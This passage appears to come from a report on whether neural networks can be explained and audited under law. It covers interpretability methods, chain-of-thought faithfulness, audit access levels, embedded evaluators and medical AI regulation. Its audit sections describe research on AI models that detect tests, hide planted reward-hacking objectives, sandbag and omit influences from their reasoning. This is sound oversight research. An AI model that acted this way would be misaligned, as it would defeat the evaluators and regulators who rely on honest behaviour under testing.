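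The researchers estimate informally that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams cover only a small part of what the model did. The method also doesn't explain the model's *attention*, meaning how it selects which earlier words to draw on. In a prompt that asked for the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seems to have worked by changing this selection, so the method couldn't show it.

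A trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a diagram, and longer to test it. Each diagram explains the choice of a single token, so explaining a 300-token reply could in principle require 300 diagrams. Automation may reduce the work. *ADAG* (2026) describes software that groups and labels the features without human help, and tests it on questions about state capitals. Other researchers had already found a very similar two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, so the Dallas result does not seem to be unique to Claude.

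A newer method produces text instead of diagrams. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a list of a language model's internal numbers in words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. But the description could still be partly wrong or mislead a human reader, because the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked its main findings with other methods.

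The two best-known groups in this field no longer concentrate on explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has also shifted, towards finding the causes of a model's specific misbehaviour and catching problems that aren't stated in its output. A full explanation may still be possible, but legislators shouldn't count on one soon.

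### Are single neurons understandable after all?

Circuit tracing needs a second model because researchers had largely given up on interpreting the network's own units, or neurons. A single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, a neuron reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, *superposition*, was that a network has more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

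In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this. It estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, researchers had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

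Cammarata's explanation is that a neuron often starts with one job and takes on related ones. For example, one neuron at first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the final list of examples might take them for a random mixture. Cammarata calls the audits behind the 90% figure preliminary and warns that the figure depends on how much weight weak activity is given and what counts as a single job.

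Two studies published in November support parts of his claim with more formal tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on Anthropic's research blog, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about the Gospels and to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

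Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron's role and tested whether the description predicted the neuron's behaviour. Using only the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also concede that some neurons mix unrelated roles.

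Even when individual neurons can be interpreted, an output is hard to explain because it depends on so many of them. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model with only a 2.9% rise in its loss, but this still leaves 320 active neurons per layer for every token. A reply of 300 tokens would involve 96,000 activations in each layer. The number also seems to grow with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

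If these findings hold up, a regulator could look up the neurons related to nationality, for example, and check whether they were active when the mortgage chatbot advised someone against applying. The regulator could then switch them off and rerun the prompt to see whether they affected the advice. If they did, that would be useful evidence of discrimination from the model itself instead of an imitation of it.

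But the dictionary would not give the reasons for the advice. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, even though the neurons involved are readable. A bank would still need a way to condense thousands of small contributions into a few sentences and to show that it left out nothing important. Finding no suspicious neuron would also be weak evidence of fairness, because the relevant information might be spread over neurons that look harmless. These studies examined language and image models, so they don't show whether the units in a small lending network are equally readable.

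### Asking the model to explain itself

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A bank could log this text for each decision, almost for free, and present it as the reasons. The text would be a good explanation only if it included the factors that influenced the answer.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases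 and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Hints that appealed to someone's opinion had one of the lowest rates, 53.9%. This would be a problem for the bank if its model deferred to a confident loan officer's note in the file, because the model's reasoning might not mention the note.

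These rates depend on how researchers count and which text they read. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In a keyword search reported in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 87.5% of the hidden reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users did. Some of this gap is expected because answers are shorter. But an applicant would normally see only the answer, which is the worse of the two explanations.

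*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reasonably objects to the whole test, arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A summary may leave things out without misrepresenting the rest. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the model relied on it either, because the model may bring it up only when checking its answer at the end. Researchers who monitor models for dangerous plans can probably accept incomplete reasoning as long as it usually shows the plan, but a woman who wants to know why the bank refused her can't if it leaves out what decided her case.

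Circuit tracing has shown that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. One path inside the model estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and it had learned to do addition separately.

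In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that models can report on a limited set of their internal representations, but not on the much larger amount of processing that happens automatically. If this holds generally, even a model trained to be perfectly honest would sometimes give an incomplete account of itself.

The newest models may be worse in this respect. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A law that accepted a model's written reasoning as the reasons for its output would therefore rely on evidence that may be becoming less reliable. The bank should still log the text, because it can contain useful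 leads, but should test any reason in it by changing the relevant fact and rerunning the model.

### Does mathematics rule out an explanation?

The methods so far might simply be immature. In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) ask whether some requirements are impossible to meet on any digital computer, however good the methods become. They conclude that demands such as transparency and a right to explanation may be impossible to meet under certain conditions. Those conditions need careful examination because this is the strongest form of the incompatibility claim.

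They make three main assumptions:

- The computer is a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer with unlimited time and memory.
- The inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many decimal places. The machine can ask for as many digits as it likes, but must answer after finitely many.
- A system is trustworthy only if its results are verifiably correct.

Their first theorem concerns sorting inputs into classes, such as "grant" and "refuse". If two classes come arbitrarily close to each other, no algorithm can sort every input correctly. The rule "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income" shows why. Suppose an applicant's percentage begins 40.000000. The bank should refuse her only if a later digit is not zero. The computer can keep reading digits but may never find out whether there is such a digit.

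This example contains no neural network. The theorem applies equally to a one-line rule that everyone understands, so it can't be a reason to prohibit neural networks in particular.

The second theorem is about learning. For any training algorithm, any fixed number of examples and any margin of error, there is some network whose weights the algorithm can't recover to within that margin, whichever examples of the network's behaviour it receives. This holds for all the usual designs with at least three units in the first layer. It means that no training method works for every possible network, but training may still work in typical cases, and the bank's network may still be accurate.

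Both problems disappear if the numbers have a fixed number of decimal places and the inputs stay within limits. Only finitely many inputs are then possible, so an algorithm could in principle look up the right class for each in a table. Boche and colleagues also prove this, but add that no algorithm can determine in general whether such a rounded version faithfully represents the original problem.

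This last difficulty hardly matters for the bank, because its figures are already in cents and whole months and have no finer detail for rounding to lose. It matters more for a self-driving car or a medical sensor, which has to turn a continuous physical process into numbers. Its engineers can't expect a general procedure to certify the conversion in every case, but they may be able to prove it adequate in a particular one.

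The step from these theorems to a right to explanation is the weakest part of the argument. The theorems are about whether a system can always give the correct answer, while an explanation tells someone why it gave the answer it did, even if that answer was wrong. The bank could refuse a creditworthy woman and still establish, by rerunning the network with a lower card balance, that it would then have accepted her. Boche and colleagues call their own notion of trustworthiness rather strict and say others are easier to put into practice.

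According to Stanovsky and colleagues, nobody knows an efficient general method for proving even that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the prompt. But such proofs are possible for small networks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, more than twice as many as the bank's network has in its two hidden layers.

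A law would conflict with the first theorem if it required a provably correct decision for every real-valued input. The AI Act requires only an "appropriate level" of accuracy for high-risk systems. Legislators can also allow for doubtful cases near a boundary. If the bank sent everyone with a debt ratio between 39.9% and 40.1% to a loan officer, the computer would never have to calculate a ratio to the millionth decimal place.

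## Can a system be audited if nobody fully understands it?

An auditor can check how a bank manages its network, and measure how the network treats thousands of applicants, without understanding the network's weights. Neither check can rule out rare failures in untested cases. Access to a model's internals helps auditors look for such failures, but in most voluntary audits the company decides how much they may see.

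### Controls, behaviour and internals

An audit can examine the organisation, the system's behaviour or the model itself:

| What the auditor examines | At the bank | What this can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's controls | Who approved the network, who follows up complaints, whether anyone altered the log | Whether the bank follows its own procedures | Whether those procedures catch the network's mistakes |
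| The system's behaviour | Scores for thousands of real or invented applicants | How often the network errs on applicants like these | How it treats other kinds of applicant |
| The model's internals | Weights, and activity during a decision | Whether the model represents something, such as nationality, and whether that changes the output | Most of what else the model does |

The Illinois audit mainly concerns controls, while the journalists who examined COMPAS measured behaviour. Both kinds of audit can be done on a complete black box, but neither can replace the other. A bank with excellent approval procedures may still run a network that misjudges people who have recently moved. Another bank's network may do well in every test, but nobody there would notice if it got worse.

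### How far the comparison with accounting goes

Financial auditors can audit a company without understanding everything it does or knowing what its bookkeeper was thinking. They check that no employee can both approve and make a payment, examine a sample of transactions, and ask the bank to confirm the company's balance.

This approach works well for an AI system's past decisions. If the log is complete, the bank's loan decisions in 2026 form a fixed list, like a year's invoices. An auditor can draw a random sample from it and estimate how often the bank broke its own rules that year.

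Auditing works less well for judging whether an AI system's decisions were right. An invoice for 40 chairs is correct if 40 chairs arrived. But when a bank refuses a woman a loan, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid it, so the auditor has nothing to compare the refusal with. People also want to learn from an AI audit how the system will behave next year, whereas an opinion on a company's accounts mostly covers a year that has ended.

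### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose an auditor tests the mortgage chatbot with 3,000 questions drawn at random from last year's log, and experts find no seriously wrong answer. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is:

**(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰**

If *p* = 0.1%, the chatbot's chance of passing all 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number of tests with no failures, the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

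This is useful, but a bank that answers a million questions a year could still give almost 1,000 seriously wrong answers. Showing that the rate of such errors is below one in a million would take about three million tests without one, and somebody would have to judge each answer.

The limit is also an average over all the questions. If 30 of the 3,000 came from self-employed customers, the clean result shows only that the failure rate for them is below about 10%. The sample won't cover any new type of mortgage that the bank launches next year.

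The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't pick their questions at random. Once someone finds a phrase that makes the chatbot reveal another customer's data, they can reuse it and share it. The calculation also fails if the bank has seen the tests. If engineers correct the chatbot on the questions it got wrong and the auditor repeats them, a clean second round is only weak evidence of how the chatbot will answer other questions.

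Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without additional assumptions. Here the assumption is that future questions will resemble last year's.

### Models that recognise a test

Auditors must also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Language models might do something similar without being programmed to. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, mentions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

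An auditor can make tests harder for a model to detect by reusing real conversations, but can't be sure from the answers alone whether the model detected them. If it did, 3,000 tests without a failure might show only that it behaves well when it detects a test.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model can come too late. Companies use new models internally long before releasing them, and a model could do serious damage in that period. Apollo cites the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face as an incident that occurred much earlier in development than such tests do.

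### From queries to weights and training data

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Use that information to guide the search |
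| White-box | Weights, internal activity and permission to retrain | Calculate attacks directly, study the internals, look for hidden abilities |
| De facto white-box | The same analyses, run on the company's servers | Everything above, without being able to copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the company's own test results | Trace a problem to its cause and choose tests that the company skipped |

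Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, so an auditor may have the weights but no training data, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues also count technical help from the developer's staff as outside-the-box access.

They argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because it hides the system's components. For example, the bank's chatbot may have a filter that blocks bad answers. An auditor who can only send queries can't tell whether the model itself is safe or the filter is catching its mistakes. The difference would matter a great deal if someone found a way around the filter.

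White-box access also makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor with the weights can calculate how the output changes with each part of the input, using the same method that training uses to adjust the weights. The auditor can then change the input in the direction that leads to a failure fastest. Without the weights, the auditor has to estimate that direction from many queries. The advantage is largest for images because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts.

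Auditors can run another test if they are allowed to retrain the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this may hide an ability without removing it. In several studies cited by Casper and colleagues, researchers undid most of a language model's safety training by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same learns what the model could do if someone stole it or got past its safeguards.

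A model's internals may also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Queries can rule this out only for the cases tested. Finding that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes the two groups would be stronger evidence, although the methods for establishing this are still imperfect.

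The 2024 paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing, calling it the minimum for an informative audit and pointing out that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Black-box testing also works on any type of model and carries less risk of leaks than stronger forms of access. Google went further in 2021, telling EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated but concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

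How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on the system. The bank's lending network takes twenty figures and answers almost instantly, so an auditor can learn a lot about it from millions of queries alone. A chatbot accepts any text, so even millions of queries would cover only a tiny part of what customers might write.

### The search for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic tested what auditors with different access could find. They deliberately gave a language model a bad objective and asked four teams to discover it.

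The objective concerned reward models, which are automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of the flaws and to conceal this. The resulting model wrote its answers to score well with the graders, even when this made the answers worse for the user.

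The four teams had three days and didn't know what the researchers had done to the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they studied the model's internal features, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and searched the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams are a small sample, and their skills may have differed. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data may have made the task unusually easy, because they included documents describing the flaws the model exploited. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

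*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test to hide an ability. One team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and another tried to identify them. Even with access to the models' internals, the second team couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Training a model on a correct example brought out hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

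### Checks that protect secrets

Companies worry that auditors will leak their weights or methods. Casper and colleagues answer that other industries have dealt with the same problem. Auditors can work in a secure room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. They can also write their tests on a mock model, and the company can run them on the real one. Contracts can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers, so their own employees may be a greater risk than auditors.

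Zero-knowledge proofs could let an auditor check some claims without any access to the weights. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply them to a case like the bank's, in which a lender must prove that its credit scores come from an approved network. The procedure has four steps:

1. The bank gives the auditor a hash of the approved network, so it can't swap in another one unnoticed.
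2. Software rewrites the network as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with lookup tables for other operations.
3. For a chosen applicant, the bank calculates the score and a proof that the approved network produces it.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The team measured how long the proofs took on a desktop workstation. For a credit network with about 7,800 weights, slightly more than the bank's, a proof took 0.74 seconds to produce and 0.15 seconds to check. The ordinary calculation takes about seven millionths of a second, so producing the proof took roughly 100,000 times as long. That is fast enough for checking a few hundred disputed decisions, but producing proofs for a million decisions would take the workstation almost nine days. Each proof for an image network with 3.5 million weights took 7.8 seconds.

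The rewriting rounds the network's numbers, which can change a result by up to about 0.1%. This would matter only to applicants almost exactly at the limit. A more serious gap is that the proof covers the network whose hash the auditor holds, which may not be the one the bank uses for its customers, so the auditor needs a separate check that they match. The proof also shows only that the calculation was correct, so an unfair network would pass as easily as a fair one.

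Proofs for much larger models have recently become practical enough to demonstrate. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a response. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), it handles 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights on a single high-end chip. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. That is still too much computation for every conversation, but a provider could attach proofs to a random sample of real answers, which would help show that customers get the model the auditor examined.

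### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside testers used to see little more than the model. OpenAI has let them test early versions before release since GPT-4. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

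In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require redactions.

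The first report showed how much this power matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

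METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing it.

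Readers of a company's accounts are in a similar position, since they don't see the auditor's working papers. But in the United States a public board, the PCAOB, sets common standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. No comparable body inspects METR's work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator who may lose access has a reason to avoid conflict even if nobody makes a threat.

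### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

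Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms, which can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first report | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How far AI speeds up research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
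| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That the company redacted evidence, and whether findings depend on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

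*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because Apollo argued for embedding evaluators partly because internal use can be dangerous.

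Under its terms, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

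Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Interviews matter because employees can point out what auditors have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

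### Too few auditors and no common standard

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale of how much an audit can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, defines four "AI assurance levels". Level 1 is a time-limited audit with restricted access, roughly like the outside testing companies already arranged. Higher levels require deeper access and more continuous checking. At level 4, auditors could detect deception by the company, which would make their findings reliable enough for an international treaty. AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

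A scale like this would help readers who are now told only that "independent experts" have examined a model. OpenAI's pilots give assessors some unusually sensitive material, but they are short and narrow, so they seem closer to the bottom than the top.

Few organisations could do the more demanding work. METR, for example, evaluates for both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it as an assessor, which shows how easily a developer can become an evaluator's customer or potential buyer. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and it wants evaluators who understand advanced models but hold no shares in the companies they assess. From 2028, the Illinois law will require large frontier developers to find a qualified auditor every year.

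Companies can audit their own systems more easily than outsiders can, and their auditors know those systems better. But as Verma and colleagues point out, companies rarely publish the results of internal audits, and outsiders don't regard these audits as independent. Verma and colleagues also find that AI auditors lack the standard tools and measures that auditors have in finance and healthcare. Two auditors could therefore test the same chatbot in different ways and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

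Some groups have begun to write common rules. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to report its working conditions. This should make it easier to compare the access different evaluators had, but it wouldn't settle how safe a model must be to pass.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Financial audits work similarly, in that managers prepare the accounts and an auditor tests them. But accounting rules determine what the accounts must contain. An AI developer could choose claims that are easy to prove, unless a regulator or standards body decides which claims it must make.

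## Have strict record-keeping rules kept neural networks out of medicine, aviation and banking?

Strict record-keeping rules have not kept neural networks out of medicine or banking, where regulators mostly accept evidence that a network performs well. In aviation, such rules still keep networks out of the on-board functions whose failure would be most dangerous. All three industries required traceable records before deep learning became common, so their experience is better evidence about whether neural networks are incompatible with such rules than predictions about the GDPR are.

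| | Medicine (US) | Aviation (EU and US) | Banking (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established rule | Design records, and evidence of safety before sale | Links from code to requirements | Validation by people who didn't build the model |
| What it assumed | The software stays as the regulator assessed it | People derive the code from requirements | Experts can assess the theory behind a model |
| What changed | Companies can agree future changes in advance | Regulators are drafting rules for learned behaviour | Guidance from 2026 accepts other evidence than theory |
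| In use | 1,614 authorised AI devices, including many neural networks | Mainly demonstrations and support tools; no public count | Fraud detection and some credit scores; no public count |
| Still outside | No authorised device uses generative AI | Learning in flight; the two most critical levels | Generative AI and agents, which the guidance doesn't cover |

### Medicine: tests of the finished device

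Since 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required makers of all but the simplest medical devices to keep design records. They must record what the device has to do, how the design achieves this and which tests confirmed it. A company could, for example, link the requirement "detect bleeding in a brain scan" to a test on 1,000 scans, without having to link it to particular weights in the network.

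Most devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI-enabled devices on an earlier version of the FDA's public list, and 1,195 of them were cleared this way.

The list begins in 1995 with PAPNET, which used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells in cervical smears for a person to examine. The FDA had approved a neural network about two decades before critics warned that European rules would make such systems illegal. It authorised ten AI devices in the first ten years and 253 in 2024.

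The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries by 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A year earlier it had 1,451. The list doesn't give the type of model, so it doesn't show how many devices use neural networks. Most of the recent radiology entries probably do, because neural networks have dominated image analysis for about a decade. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA compiles the list from product codes and device summaries and doesn't regard it as exhaustive. An entry means that a company may sell the device, but doesn't show whether hospitals use it.

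The FDA authorised LumineticsCore in 2018, under the name IDx-DR, after the company showed how often the system was right, without requiring anyone to explain what each weight contributed. The system examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and can recommend a referral without a specialist looking at the image. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without.

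### Frozen models and changes agreed in advance

The FDA wrote its older rules for software that would stay the same after the agency assessed it. A company needed a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so most companies have sold frozen models, which keep the same weights until the company releases a new version.

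Freezing a network makes an incident much easier to investigate, because the hospital can identify the version it used and run the scan through it again. But a frozen network can't adapt, so its results may get worse if, for example, the hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images.

In December 2022 Congress gave companies a way to get future changes approved in advance, and the FDA published its final guidance on these *predetermined change control plans* two years later. A plan has three parts. For a network that detects bleeding in the brain, they might look like this:

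1. The company describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the network on images from new scanners.
2. It sets out how it will collect the images, retrain and test. It might promise to release an update only if the new version finds at least as many bleeds as the old one in 2,000 scans that neither version has trained on.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and how the changes could affect one another.

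Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. It would still need a new submission to use the same network for detecting tumours, because the plan doesn't cover that. This works for neural networks because the company commits to a procedure and a test result, and it doesn't have to predict the new weights to do so.

### What the public can see

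Each entry in the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* links to the agency's public documents about the device. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA left most of what applicants had submitted out of these documents.

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lin and colleagues reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. About 47% of the summaries omitted the design of the study that tested the device, and 53% omitted the size of the training sample. Over 95% gave no demographic information, so a doctor usually couldn't tell whether the company had tested the device on patients like hers.

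The study doesn't show that the companies failed to keep records, or that the FDA never saw them. An inspector may be able to trace a device that has almost no public documentation. But independent researchers can't check the FDA's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it, and the number of authorised devices doesn't indicate how good that evidence was.

### Utah reduces physician review in stages

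On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. The last column below applies the rule of thumb from the chatbot audit, 3 divided by the number of cases without a failure:

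| Patients | What physicians do | What a record without serious errors would show |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | An error rate below about 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Review every prescription afterwards | An error rate below about 0.6% |
| After that | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but it would be far too high for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose. The limits hold only if later patients resemble the first 500 and the reviewing physicians notice every serious error.

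Utah had already allowed an AI agent from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In the first five months the system generally agreed with physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But the sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. The state has since started an independent review.

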